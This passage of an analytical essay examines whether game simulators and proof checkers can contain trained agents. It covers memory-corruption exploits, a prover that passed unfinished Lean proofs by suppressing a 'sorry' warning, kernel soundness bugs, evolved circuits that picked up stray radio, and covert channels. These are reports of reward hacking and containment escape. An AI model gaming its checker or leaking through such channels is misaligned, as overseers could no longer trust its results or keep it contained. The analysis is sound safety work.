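The other version, 45 lines long, stores its passwords and secrets in an array, which it searches from the start each time. None of the stored numbers is an address, so changing one can't send the program to the wrong part of memory. Dullien's proof lists everything flipping one bit can do to a stored pair and shows that an attacker who can't flip bits could get the same output through normal requests.

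| Effect of the flip | Resulting state | How to get the same output without a flip |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a password to an unused one | Sane | Withdraw the pair and store its secret under the new password |
| Makes two stored passwords equal | Weird | Keep one of the pairs under a password that nobody else uses, and request it when needed |
| Changes a secret to another nonzero number | Sane | Withdraw the pair and store it again with the new secret |
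| Changes a secret to zero | Weird | Send an invalid request, which also prints 0 |
| Changes a password to zero | Sane | Withdraw the pair, which empties the slot |

Any further request from either kind of weird state leads to a state of the same kind or back to a sane one, so the attacker has very little to program with. Changing the defender's password doesn't help the attacker either, because it replaces one unknown number with another.

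Imitating a flip can take extra requests. The server puts a new pair in the first empty slot, so an attacker who wants a particular slot may have to fill as many as 4,999 others and empty them afterwards. That takes 9,998 requests, which Dullien rounds up to 10,000. An attacker who can flip a bit and interacts with the server *n* times therefore succeeds with probability at most (*n* + 10,000) / 2^32, which means the flip helps no more than 10,000 extra guesses out of 4.3 billion would.

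The proof covers only a single flip, assumes that the server is secure when nobody corrupts its memory, and leaves readers to check two of its steps against the code. But it shows that people can sometimes prove a program unexploitable, even against an attacker who can cause an error at will, instead of relying on having failed to find an attack.

The linked-list version is more worrying because it does almost nothing except maintain two lists, yet one wrong bit is enough to break it. So the fact that the rules of Go fit on a page or two is not much evidence that a Go engine is safe. Expert opinion isn't very strong evidence either. Dullien cites memory errors in the Sendmail mail program and the Apache web server that were exploited after many specialists had believed this was impossible.

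The safer server is slower because it searches the whole row. Training can require millions of games, so simulator developers have a reason to prefer the faster, more fragile design.

### The tic-tac-toe crash

The tic-tac-toe program that crashed its opponents came from a graduate AI class that Risto Miikkulainen taught at the University of Texas at Austin in 1997. The course ended with a five-in-a-row tournament on an infinite board. According to Lehman and colleagues, most students submitted programs that searched ahead for good moves. One entry instead used a neural network trained by evolution, based on an earlier method for playing Othello. The network took in the board and output the coordinates of its move. Its output units used an exponential function, so it could choose squares extremely far away.

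Evolution favored playing such a distant move straight away because it won many games. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the new square, ran out of memory, crashed, and forfeited the match. If a program stored each square in one byte, a move 100,000 squares away both horizontally and vertically would require about 10 gigabytes, far more than a student's computer had in 1997.

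The opponents stopped running, so the network had no weird machine to program. It won without gaining control over anything. The crash fits better with a rival definition in *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (Paykin, Mertens and colleagues, 2019), which compares a program in its source language with the compiled version that a computer runs. An attack is an exploit if it makes the compiled version behave in a way that the source version never could, whatever the source version interacted with. In one of the paper's examples, a language with unlimited memory runs on a machine with limited memory, and any input that exhausts the memory is an exploit. The tournament had the same mismatch between an infinite board in the rules and a finite one in each computer.

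This definition is based on a program's behaviour, whereas Dullien's is based on the states behind it. Paykin and colleagues don't count a C program as exploited if it breaks the rules of its language harmlessly, although they say it would count under Dullien's approach. Their definition can also exclude attacks that seem harmful. In one example, an attacker tricks a program into printing a password written in its code, which doesn't count because another valid C program could have printed the same characters.

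### Why 362 moves are not enough to close a simulator

The same trick would fail against a Go engine that accepts only 362 inputs, because the agent can't name a distant point and the board never needs to grow. But a small set of inputs doesn't necessarily make a simulator closed.

However, an attacker can spread an attack over many moves. Each move is one of at most 362 options, so it can carry up to log₂ 362, or about 8.5, bits of information. A game of 200 moves can therefore carry up to about 1,700 bits, or 212 bytes. Harmful inputs can be smaller than this. kirancodes.me (2026) describes a 156-byte file that caused a memory error in the software underneath Lean, a language for writing and checking proofs.

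Although the board has a fixed size, the history of the game keeps growing, and a Go engine has to store it to enforce the rule against repeating positions. Suppose its programmer reserved room for 1,000 positions and forgot to check for longer games. People would hardly ever reach the limit, but agents in training play strange games and might keep filling the board and capturing stones for much longer. Position 1,001 would then overwrite whatever the program stored next to the history in memory, with a value that depended on the agent's moves.

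The result would depend on the programming language. In some languages, the program would stop with an error. The C standard guarantees nothing about a program that goes past the end of an array. Paykin and colleagues note that compiled C programs will almost always read the memory beyond the end without reporting an error.

A simple check on the length of the history would prevent this problem, and a tic-tac-toe program that stored only the occupied squares could have handled a very distant move. A simulator is closed if its implementation handles every accepted input correctly, and accepting fewer inputs only makes such an implementation easier to write. As with the unwinding theorem, a proof about single moves is enough, because if each move takes the engine from one sane state to another, no sequence of moves can leave it in a weird state.

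### Running new code on a games console

Human players have made some console games run code that was not part of the game, using only the dozen or so buttons on a controller. The best-known example is *Super Mario World*, a Nintendo game from 1990. Players have turned it into other simple games while it was running, without modifying the console or the cartridge.

In general terms, this works because the player influences many of the numbers in the console's memory, such as the positions of characters, and the processor can also read those numbers as instructions. The player arranges objects so that their stored positions form a tiny program, then triggers a bug that sends the processor to that part of memory. The tiny program can store further button presses as instructions, which lets the player enter a longer program.

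These steps match the stages of Dullien's definition. Once the processor is running the player's code, the player can use the processor's well-documented instructions instead of an awkward weird machine. Dullien suggests that this is why attackers have usually preferred to take over a program's flow of instructions, although the password server example shows that they don't always need to.

Unlike a typical game-playing agent, the players could study the game's machine code, watch its memory change and build on each other's discoveries. They also wanted control for its own sake. The Q\*bert agents used ordinary game controls to trigger a fault that nobody could explain, but this only earned them points. Whether training could lead an agent to a longer exploit like the players' depends partly on how the agent searches when most steps bring no reward.

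Researchers tend to run old games in an emulator, which imitates the console on a modern computer. Code that took over the imitated console would still be inside the emulator and would need another bug to reach the host computer. A Go engine that runs directly on the host doesn't have this extra layer.

### Proof checkers

A proof checker is a program that verifies mathematical proofs written in a formal language. Developers use proof checkers to train provers, which are AI systems that write proofs. The prover submits a proof and receives a reward if the checker accepts it. A proof checker is probably the strictest closed environment in common use, because its designers set out to make false results impossible, whereas most people who write game engines mainly want them to work.

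Lean relies on a small core program called the *kernel* to check each proof against the basic rules of logic. The rest of the system can be large and contain mistakes. For example, a faulty *tactic* (a command that searches for steps of a proof) might propose an invalid step, but the kernel should reject it. People therefore have to trust only the kernel.

The guarantee still depends on the proof reaching the kernel, the kernel being correct, the software and hardware beneath it working, and the formal statement meaning what people think it means. An error in the kernel is especially serious. If the kernel accepts a single proof of "False", a prover can use it to prove any statement, because anything follows from a contradiction.

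### A prover that bypassed the kernel

In the best-documented case of a trained prover exploiting Lean, the proofs never reached Lean's kernel. The paper *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained the prover. In each round, the model wrote 32 candidate proofs for each of 256 problems, and each proof earned a reward of 1 if Lean verified it and 0 if not.

The paper reported that the smaller of two models, with 7 billion parameters, solved 13 problems from the Putnam mathematics competition that the 671-billion-parameter model had failed to solve, raising the total from 49 to 62 out of 658. Under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning", the paper noted that the small model often used an unusual technique in problems about the sizes of finite sets.

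Jiang (2025) started the forum thread *DeepSeek-Prover V2* on 30 April. The next day, a Lean user pointed out there that the paper's two printed examples of the technique didn't seem to prove anything. Another user tested both examples and found them incomplete.

Rute (2025) explained in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* how this happened. Lean allows the placeholder "sorry" in place of a missing part of a proof, but normally warns that the proof is unfinished. The model had learned to combine a certain change of type with a tactic that inserts "sorry" when its search fails. In Lean 4.9.0, which DeepSeek used, this combination suppressed the warning and kept Lean from sending the theorem to the kernel. DeepSeek's check found no problem, so the unfinished proof counted as correct.

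At least three published proofs relied on this bug, including two of the small model's Putnam solutions. The third was in another benchmark, miniF2F, where Rute expected the score to change by only one problem. The bug was already fixed in newer versions of Lean, though he didn't know whether anyone had noticed it before. He also pointed out that a standard command for listing a theorem's assumptions would have exposed the fake proofs by reporting that the theorem didn't exist.

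The model could write the necessary text (reach), it came across the combination while exploring (discovery), and the reward counted the result as a proof (payoff). A participant in Rute's thread predicted that every prover trained by reinforcement learning would use such a flaw if it found one. The developers presented the exploit as a new mathematical skill, so its consequences went beyond the checker.

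### Errors in the kernel itself

In July 2026, people working with AI found errors in the kernel too. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), an attacker could use it to make the kernel accept a proof of "False". But the attack required a malicious *metaprogram*, a program inside a Lean file that runs while Lean processes the file, and such programs already had simpler ways of getting bad proofs accepted. A prover that can submit whole Lean files can therefore run code as well as propose proofs. Lean's developers recommend checking untrusted proofs with a separate tool called comparator, which this bug did not affect.

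Another bug that month did affect comparator. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independently written checker, accepted the disproof, according to the computer security website Openwall (2026). The kernel had failed to check part of a complicated type definition. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False" and reported it on 28 July. The developers pushed a fix an hour later, according to extracts from their own account posted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

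Nanoda didn't have the kernel's bug, but the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) says that Kumar had shown how to exploit that bug and an unrelated one in nanoda at the same time. This weakens a common argument for using two checkers. If each wrongly accepted one bad proof in a thousand, and their mistakes were independent, both would accept only one in a million. But that calculation applies to bad proofs that arise by accident, and someone choosing the proof can look for one that triggers both mistakes.

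The developers report only that Kumar produced the disproof with AI assistance. His case is good evidence that people can find kernel bugs with AI's help, but it doesn't show that a prover in training would find one without being asked. The DeepSeek case is better evidence about training, although the bug there was much easier to reach. According to Openwall, Leo de Moura, who created Lean, expects more cases like Kumar's and told users that AI systems are very good at exploiting kernel bugs.

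The Lean Language Reference describes further kernel fixes, including one for an error that the independent checker nanoda shared. The developers believe that lean4lean, another independent checker, did not have the error. Few game engines have several independent implementations whose authors compare them for such errors, so bugs in game engines are probably less likely to be found.

### Errors around the kernel

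A correct kernel still runs on other software. The memory error that kirancodes.me describes was in Lean's runtime, which is written in C++ and which every Lean program depends on. Tests of a file-compression program that its developers had proved correct in Lean revealed this error, as well as a way to crash the program with a bad archive. When bumbledraven (2026) shared the post on the forum Hacker News as *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug*, a reader objected that neither bug was in the proven code. The reader was right, but an attacker can also use errors outside the proven code, and a memory error in the runtime is a typical way into a weird state.

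The display of results can also be wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean appearing to accept a very short proof of a theorem that took mathematicians centuries to prove. The security company found the flaw in a function that extracts part of a string, while testing GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer. It stresses that the kernel was not unsound.

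Even if all the software works, the problem may be badly written. Rute noted that some problems in ProverBench, a benchmark that DeepSeek released with its prover, were false or vacuously true. A vacuously true problem has assumptions that contradict each other, so a prover can derive the conclusion without doing the intended mathematics, and the kernel correctly accepts the proof. *ProofGate*, an audit of published AI proofs, therefore checks separately whether a proof is genuine, whether the formal statement matches the original problem, and whether the problem is vacuous. Fixing the kernel can help only with the first of these checks.

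## Physical effects that the simulator's rules leave out

Even a bug-free Go engine runs on a chip that warms up, draws current and gives off faint radio waves. Whether an agent could learn to use such effects depends mainly on where its score comes from. The clearest evidence comes from two experiments in which evolutionary searches designed electronic circuits that relied on physical effects the researchers hadn't planned for.

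### The evolved radio

Paul Layzell was trying to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady electrical wave. Engineers usually set an oscillator's timing with a capacitor, which stores charge, and a resistor, which controls how quickly the charge drains away. Large capacitors are hard to build into chips, so Layzell wanted an oscillator without capacitors. He gave the search ten transistors and no capacitors, as Bird and Layzell describe in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors*.

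The transistors plugged into an "evolvable motherboard", a circuit board with electronic switches that could connect its parts in any combination. Bird, Layzell and colleagues report in *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* that it had about 1,500 switches and that a computer could set them all in under a millisecond. Each candidate circuit was a list of switch settings. The computer set the switches, waited 5 milliseconds for the circuit to settle, and took 20 readings of its output over the next 2 milliseconds.

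The score rewarded a strong signal, a frequency near 25 kHz (25,000 cycles per second), and a steady frequency:

score = *a* + *k* × (*f*_min / *f*_max) × (*f*_target − |*f*_target − *f*|)

Here *a* is the average strength of the output, *f* is its average frequency, and *f*_min and *f*_max are the lowest and highest of the 20 frequency readings. The constant *k* converts frequency into volts, so that the 25 kHz target corresponds to 3 volts. A steady 25 kHz signal therefore added 3 to the score for strength, a steady 20 kHz signal added 2.4, and a signal that averaged 25 kHz but varied between 20 and 30 kHz added only 2. At 60 Hz or below, only strength counted, so circuits could not earn frequency points for the 50 Hz hum of the mains supply.

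In preliminary experiments, Layzell rewarded only real oscillation. Transistors oscillate only under precise conditions that a random circuit almost never meets, so the search had nothing to improve on. He then rewarded the strength of any output, even noise, which got the search started.

Of 20 runs, 10 produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored well. Dharna and colleagues call the score near-perfect, though Bird and Layzell say only that it was high. But an oscilloscope, which displays voltage over time, showed that these circuits produced a weak signal whose frequency jumped about. They were amplifiers, and they seemed to be amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory. The radio signals were steady enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a good score.

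A radio receiver needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. Bird and Layzell found that the metal tracks printed on the board were acting as the aerial. The tracks led to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms, so the input drew almost no current. In many of the circuits that failed to oscillate, the output voltage rose and stayed high when someone held a hand close to the board, and it fell if the person was earthed. This confirmed that the input was sensitive enough for a radio. The evidence about the source of the signal is weaker. Bird and Layzell introduce their explanation with "it seems", and they don't report turning the computers off to see whether the signal disappeared.

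Layzell intended the transistors to be the working parts and the switches and tracks to be just wiring. But the score depended only on the output, so the search kept any arrangement that raised the score.

### Other things the circuits depended on

In earlier experiments, Layzell had found circuits that stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope he was using to examine them. Current had been flowing through the oscilloscope to ground. When he simulated one of these circuits with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope, it worked.

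Some of the successful oscillators stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, even though the mains supply was extensively filtered. Once the computer had set the switches again, the oscillators worked whether the iron was on or off. But they failed if the computer set the same switches in a different order, perhaps because the original order left some charge in the right place.

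Nobody worked out exactly what set the frequency of the successful oscillators. Replacing their transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. A simulated circuit didn't oscillate, even when it included all the stray capacitance the researchers expected in the real one.

Bird and Layzell argue that it is practically impossible for a simulation to evolve a new kind of sensor like the radio. Someone has to write down how each stimulus affects each simulated part, and they will leave out whatever seems irrelevant. If they leave out radio waves, nothing in the simulation can evolve to detect them. Sims's swimming creatures show that a simulation can still contain effects its programmer didn't know about, but those effects came from the code. The argument also applies only to the simulated world, so it doesn't by itself rule out an agent using the physics of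 the computer running the simulation, which is a physical object just as Layzell's board was.

### Thompson's tone discriminator

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic cells can be rewired by loading new settings into its memory. He wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, giving 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would have been easy with a clock, but he didn't provide one, and many people thought the task was impossible without one. Each cell responds in less than 5 billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts more than 200,000 times as long.

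Thompson's circuit search could configure 100 cells in a corner of the chip, and each configuration took 1,800 bits. A 200-move game of Go can carry about 1,700 bits, so the search's action interface wasn't much wider than a Go-playing agent's. But Thompson's bits rewired part of the chip, whereas a Go move is data for a processor whose wiring stays the same.

To score a candidate, Thompson's equipment played it ten half-second bursts of sound, five of each tone, in random order. A separate circuit added up the output voltage during each burst, and the candidate scored higher the more its average output differed between the two tones. The measuring circuit responded slightly differently to the two frequencies, so candidates that simply copied the input to the output earned a small score. The search got stuck on them until Thompson adjusted the formula so that they scored zero.

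In earlier experiments he had recorded only whether the output voltage counted as a logical 1 or a logical 0. Those experiments failed because small improvements did not raise a circuit's score. With the finer measurement, the circuit's visible errors disappeared after about 4,100 generations. The full run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. He first traced the wiring and removed everything with no path to the output, about half the circuit. A program then held cells at constant values, one after another, and restored any cell whose loss lowered the score. Some cells had effects too small for the program to detect, so Thompson also watched an oscilloscope for minutes at a time. This left 32 cells.

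Some of those 32 cells had no connected path to the output. Holding one of them at a constant value severely damaged the circuit's performance, even though none of its neighbours used that value as an input. Thompson suggested that such cells might affect their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling, but he didn't identify the mechanism. Someone checking the circuit diagram would have deleted these cells because they had no function on it.

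The circuit was also sensitive to temperature. It worked perfectly across the 10 °C range in which it had evolved, but made brief errors when Thompson heated the chip with a 60-watt light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening.

Thompson also loaded the final population of circuits into a different part of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7%, although another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score. After 100 more generations, the search had restored perfect performance. Thompson asked whether the circuit would work on a different chip of the same type, but he didn't report testing one. These results suggest that the circuit partly depended on one patch of silicon, and that further evolution could easily remove this dependence.

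### Why no running simulator is perfectly closed

Probably no real machine satisfies noninterference exactly. For example, a Go engine does more work when a move captures twenty stones than when it captures none, so it takes slightly longer, uses slightly more power and gives off slightly more heat.

Computer scientists have worried about such effects for over fifty years. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure it doesn't pass the data to the program's owner. The program might write the data to a file or hide it in the bill for its services. It might also use what Lampson called a *covert channel*, a route not intended to carry information. For example, it could alternate between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, and another program could read the message by watching how fast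 the computer was running. Shmatikov also lists power consumption as a covert channel in the lecture slides *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*.

Lampson pointed out that a suitable code could get a message through reliably however small the effect on the computer's performance, as long as it wasn't zero. Information theory shows what this costs. Suppose that an observer sees a slow response with probability 50.5% after one move and 49.5% after another. The difference, ε, is 0.01. In this symmetric case, each observation can carry about

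ε² / (2 ln 2) ≈ 0.00007 bits

The observer would need about 14,000 observations for every bit, and an engine that played a thousand moves a second could produce them in 14 seconds. A tiny ε for each move therefore doesn't guarantee a tiny ε for a long training run.

As one remedy, Lampson discussed controlling what the program feeds into each channel by slowing the program down or adding unnecessary disk activity. A Go engine could similarly take the same time over every move, but training would slow down because each move would take as long as the slowest. Another remedy is to accept some leakage but limit how much information gets out. Lampson also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system, so padding move times would leave an unknown number of other channels open.

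In Lampson's problem, though, the program's author wants the data and has arranged for something to receive it. An agent in ordinary Go training has no message to send, and nobody is timing its moves to decode one. Its moves reach the outside world, but this doesn't raise its score.

### Where the score comes from

In both circuit experiments, the score was calculated from voltage measurements on a physical device. Anything that changed the voltage could change the score, including a radio wave, an oscilloscope or a neighbouring cell. When such an effect improved the score, selection kept the circuits that used it.

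In Go self-play, the training program calculates the score from the board stored in memory. If *m* is the sequence of moves in a game and *x* is everything else that happens physically while the computer plays it, then

score in the circuit experiments = F(*m*, *x*), where *m* is the list of switch or cell settings

score in Go self-play = G(*m*)

Two games with the same moves get the same score, even if they affect the chip's temperature or radio emissions differently. The chip could still run hotter if the strongest moves happened to require more computation, but training wouldn't refine that effect or direct it towards any purpose.

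A physical effect that the simulator's rules leave out can still affect the score if it changes the moves. Suppose each player in a game has a time limit. A player could gain an advantage by creating positions that take its opponent's program longer to process, because the opponent would have time to examine fewer possibilities. The time limit makes the score depend on elapsed time, which is a physical quantity. This exploit disappears if there is no clock and both sides examine a fixed number of positions per move.

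Dharna and colleagues write that the radio cheat was possible only because evolution took place in a physical medium instead of a simplified simulation. That is a little misleading, since every simulation also takes place in a physical medium. They then give a better condition, which is that anything that can influence the objective can become part of the effective environment. Radio waves influenced Layzell's score, but they don't influence the score in Go unless they alter the computation.

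Ordinary computers are also designed to prevent that. Bird and Layzell list three properties that a device needs before selection can turn it into a new sensor:

- It is in the physical world.
- Its basic parts have no fixed roles.
- Those parts respond to many different physical influences.

A computer running Go has the first property, and its transistors may well have the third, but its processor gives every transistor a fixed role. It also keeps turning voltages back into clean 0s and 1s, which removes small disturbances before they build up. Thompson's chip was designed to do this too, but his search could connect the cells in loops with no clock, so they no longer behaved as logic. A Go engine on a normal processor is built from parts with well-specified functions, and Bird and colleagues note that such a design faces the same constraints whether someone tests it in simulation or in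 the real world.

### When a hardware fault changes the result

The exception is a fault that changes what the computer stores. A bit flip in the memory that holds the board might turn a black stone white, and a flip in the stored result might turn a loss into a win. The score then no longer depends only on the moves, and the simulator no longer follows its specification, even though its code is correct. A flip elsewhere could put the program into a weird state.

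Some memory errors occur by chance, for example when a stray particle strikes a chip. These errors add noise to training, but the agent can't learn anything from them because its actions don't affect how likely they are.

The worrying case is a fault that depends on the moves. Security researchers have known since 2014 that on many memory chips, a program's ordinary memory accesses can, in certain patterns, flip bits in cells that the program never touched. It doesn't follow that Go moves can do this. The agent doesn't choose memory accesses directly, and a Go board is small enough that a processor will usually keep it in its own fast memory rather than reread it from the main memory chips each time. None of the Go exploits described above involves such a fault.

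Even if some sequence of moves made a favourable fault slightly more likely, it would be hard to find through training. Suppose the sequence raised the chance of a win by one in a million. With wins scoring +1 and losses −1, the average score would rise by two in a million. When a player wins about half its games, the average over *N* games typically varies by about 1/√*N* through luck. This variation would shrink to the size of the benefit only after about 250 billion games.

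A reliable fault would be much easier to learn, but it would probably be specific to one machine. AlphaZero spread its self-play over 5,000 chips, so a fault that worked every time on one of them would help in only one game in 5,000. Similarly, to make his circuits more dependable, Thompson planned to test each candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. That would remove the benefit of quirks found on a single chip, but not of a weakness that all the chips shared. A fault common to a whole model of memory chip would therefore be more dangerous than one found in a single chip.

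Developers can also check for false results. The moves of a Go game determine its outcome, so a second machine can replay the recorded moves and compare the final board. This takes very little computation compared with running a neural network. The check would catch a corrupted board or result as long as the record of moves was intact and the fault didn't recur during the replay. If a fault damaged the opponent's network and made it choose bad but legal moves, the check would miss it, because the replay would reproduce those moves.

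### What a game player would need to build a radio

Arbital's entry describes a tic-tac-toe player that builds a radio and pays a bystander to punch its opponent. The example correctly shows that every game and every computer is embedded in the real world, and Layzell's evolved radio is a good reason to take it seriously. But that radio was a receiver, and it evolved on a board that let the search rearrange its connections. Arbital's agent would have to transmit and would need much more than Layzell's circuits had.

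Transmitting something is the easy part. The computers in Layzell's laboratory were apparently giving off radio waves strong enough for the evolved circuits to detect, although nobody had designed them as transmitters. A program that changed its workload could probably change those emissions, which would make them another covert channel. For a Go-playing agent to join a wireless network this way, however, all of the following would have to be true:

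- Its moves would have to control the emissions precisely enough to imitate a valid signal, at the right frequency and in the right format.
- A device within range would have to accept that signal.
- Replies would have to get back to the agent, which normally sees only the board.
- The connection would have to improve the agent's score.

Most ordinary training does not meet the last condition. In self-play there is no human opponent whom a bystander could punch, and the training program would ignore a message from the internet announcing that Black had won. The agent could benefit from the internet connection by using it to change the stored result or sabotage the opponent's program. This is the same exception as for hardware faults, but it takes many more steps.

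The agent would also have to learn the whole scheme without any intermediate reward. Both circuit experiments depended on a score that rewarded small improvements, whereas a game of Go ends in a win or a loss. A half-finished radio, or a working one that reached nobody, would not help the agent win more games. Trial and error would have to produce a working transmitter, a receiver and an attack on the score together before training could reinforce any of it.

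An agent that had learned about hardware and networks from text might plan those steps instead of stumbling on them, but it would still need moves that could carry them out. Arbital's example is therefore a sound objection to the claim that a game's rules guarantee containment, but it is very implausible as a forecast of what a program trained only by self-play will do.

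## Why an agent trained only on a game does not look beyond it

A contributor to an online AI safety forum asked why AlphaGo never spells out death threats on the board. A threat would take only ordinary moves, and a frightened opponent might resign. The contributor was objecting to the common assumption that a superintelligent program can think of anything a person could think of doing through the same channel.

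According to the contributor, AlphaGo doesn't use its stones to write threats because its model of the game contains no human psychology. Nothing in the model connects a pattern of stones with fear, or fear with resignation. AlphaGo's moves do allow it to write threats, but neither more computing power nor a bigger board with room for more text would lead it to do so.

Extra computing power only lets AlphaGo look further ahead in the game it already models. With unlimited computing power, it could work out perfect play for both sides, but it would still compare moves only by what they lead to on the board. The idealised agent AIXI is different because some of the environments it weighs have people in them from the start.

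One reply in the thread was that AlphaGo doesn't know any language, so it is like a person trying to threaten aliens without a shared language. Another was that AlphaGo learned mostly from playing itself and imitating strong players, so its training data contained almost nothing from which it could build a model of people. The same participant expected that a program trained against very accurate simulated humans would learn intimidation reasonably well, especially if the simulated humans never adapted.

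That prediction is plausible. The adversaries that beat KataGo also trained against a frozen opponent, and a simulated person who always resigned when threatened would have an equally dependable weakness. The problem is also easier in principle when the opponent is predictable, because you can check a winning plan just by playing it out, whereas a plan that must work against any opponent has to cover every possible reply.

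But the agent would first have to come across a threat. In block capitals three points wide and five points tall, a five-letter word spans the board and takes about 50 stones. The opponent can ruin it by playing on any of the points it needs. The agent would get no reward for half a word unless that was enough to alarm the simulated person. Someone in the thread suggested an experiment in which a player automatically wins if its stones spell a certain phrase, to see which training methods produce players that find the trick. They thought that starting with full threats would be slow and that the experimenters would need to start with something smaller.

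The original contributor extended the argument to a stock-picking program that can request pages from Wikipedia, saying that the program's model of web requests would contain no undiscovered security flaws, even if its real requests could exploit one. This claim is much weaker than the one about AlphaGo, because Wikipedia has articles on computers and people, while a Go board carries no information about either. People have also already used language models to find errors in Lean's kernel.

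### What self-play and tree search optimise

The details of AlphaZero's training show why it has no use for a model of its operators. Silver and colleagues adjusted the network to make the following quantity small:

loss = (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

Here *z* is the result of the game and *v* is the network's prediction of it, so (*z* − *v*)² penalises bad predictions. The search assigns the possible moves probabilities **π**, and the network assigns them probabilities **p**. The term containing both is smallest when **p** matches **π**. The remaining term penalises large values of the network's weights, θ.

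Knowing about an operator or a computer would not reduce this loss, because the game's result follows from the moves and the rules, and the search probabilities come from the rules, the network and some random noise. The network also has no data from which to learn such facts. Its input for Go is 17 grids the size of the board, or 6,137 numbers, which show each player's stones in the last eight positions and whose turn it is. The input does not include the time, the state of the computer's memory or anyone's reaction.

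The search that produces **π** looks ahead by simulating games. At each step of a simulation, it chooses the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *k* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

In this standard formula, *Q* is the average value the search has found for the move so far, *P* is the probability the network gives it, *N* is the number of visits to the position, *n* is the number of times the search has tried the move, and *k* is a constant. The search therefore favours moves that have worked well and promising moves it has rarely tried.

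In training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move. If *k* is 1, an untried move to which the network gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 earns a bonus of less than 0.003 after 800 visits, on a scale where a win is worth 1. The search will usually ignore it unless all the familiar moves look bad. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) explains that the search improves the policy because it concentrates on the moves with the highest estimated values. Silver and colleagues added random noise to the probabilities at the start of each search to keep the program exploring. With their setting for Go, most of the noise goes to a few moves in each search.

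The search also looks ahead only within Go, because it uses the exact rules that the developers supplied. If some sequence of moves crashed the program that runs the training games without affecting the search's copy of the rules, the search would predict an ordinary game. AlphaZero could learn about the crash only through the recorded results, which might gradually raise the network's estimates for the positions leading up to it. It would never come across a bug in how the engine rejects illegal moves, because it sets the probability of every illegal move to zero.

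An agent training by self-play also has no human opponent to intimidate. *Reinforcement Learning* explains that the agent models its opponent with its own policy, with the roles reversed. In test matches, AlphaZero resigned once its estimated chance of winning fell to 5%, so an opponent could make it resign only by reaching a position that it rated that low. *Learning to Play* describes self-play as a natural curriculum in which the examples go from easy to hard, but even the hardest are still Go positions.

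Whether an action earns reward doesn't depend on what the agent wants. In many common reinforcement learning methods, the training program calculates the reward and adjusts the agent, which may contain no representation of its objective. AlphaZero's network does predict who will win, but it predicts this from the board position and has no representation of a stored result that someone could change without playing.

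### Is a fixed function safe?

In a 2014 forum discussion, a commenter argued more generally that an AI can't do anything dangerous if it evaluates chess positions and outputs moves using a fixed function that comes from the game of chess and not from any premises about the world. According to the commenter, this is true even if nobody knows the details of the function.

Another participant objected that intelligence means not being confined to one narrow domain. They said that promising to give an AI only tasks like chess was like promising to make nuclear weapons safe by ensuring they can't sustain a nuclear reaction. That is a good objection to the plan's usefulness, but it doesn't show that the claim about chess programs is false.

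Being a fixed function does very little to make a program safe. A fixed function that turned radar readings into missile launches would be extremely dangerous. A chess program is safer because its outputs are chess moves and the software that receives them should only update a board. Its safety therefore depends on what the moves can affect, so someone has to check that software. The network that crashed its tic-tac-toe opponents with a single distant move was also just a function from boards to moves, and it contained no assumptions about computer memory.

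The function also changes during training. Training selects it from an enormous number of possible functions according to their results in the implemented game, which may differ from the rules. If a fault in the implementation helps a player win, training can select a function that triggers it. The argument does hold if the function has stopped changing, the engine is written correctly and the moves are used only for chess, but most of the safety then comes from the engine and from how people use the moves.

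### Could AlphaZero develop broader goals?

Jebari and Lundborg (2020), in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, argue that a program like AlphaZero can't spontaneously become a general agent, meaning one that can act in many different contexts. Their argument depends on a difference between beliefs and desires:

- An agent can acquire new beliefs by itself, through learning.
- It can acquire new desires only by deriving them from desires it already has, or through an outside influence such as a programmer or natural selection.
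- A general agent needs what they call productive desires, which can direct its behaviour across multiple contexts.
- An agent can't derive productive desires from non-productive ones.

They conclude that people could build a general agent, but that a non-general agent could not become one through self-improvement. They add that this is only one of several possible routes to superintelligent AI.

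This is a reasonable argument against thinking that AlphaZero might suddenly start pursuing money or power because it had become good enough at Go. It is a weaker reason to rule out exploits, because an agent doesn't need general agency to find one. The Q\*bert agents exploited a fault without having any goals outside the game.

It is also hard to say whether the desire to win at Go is productive. A program that wanted to win and had learned that people accept bribes could try to bribe its opponent, so its behaviour could spread to a new context without any new basic desire. If that is right, AlphaZero's narrowness depends at least as much on its beliefs, which are only about Go boards, as on its desire to win, and a program with the same goal and much broader knowledge might behave very differently.

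Finally, training is itself an outside influence. AlphaZero's training rewards only winning board games. A developer who trained one agent on many kinds of task might unintentionally give it broader desires, and the argument doesn't rule that out.

### The chance of finding a long exploit

Suppose that a Go engine has a fault that a player can trigger only by making 20 particular moves in the right order, and that nothing useful happens until the last of them. Suppose also that all 362 moves are always available. If the player moves at random, the probability of making the right 20 choices is

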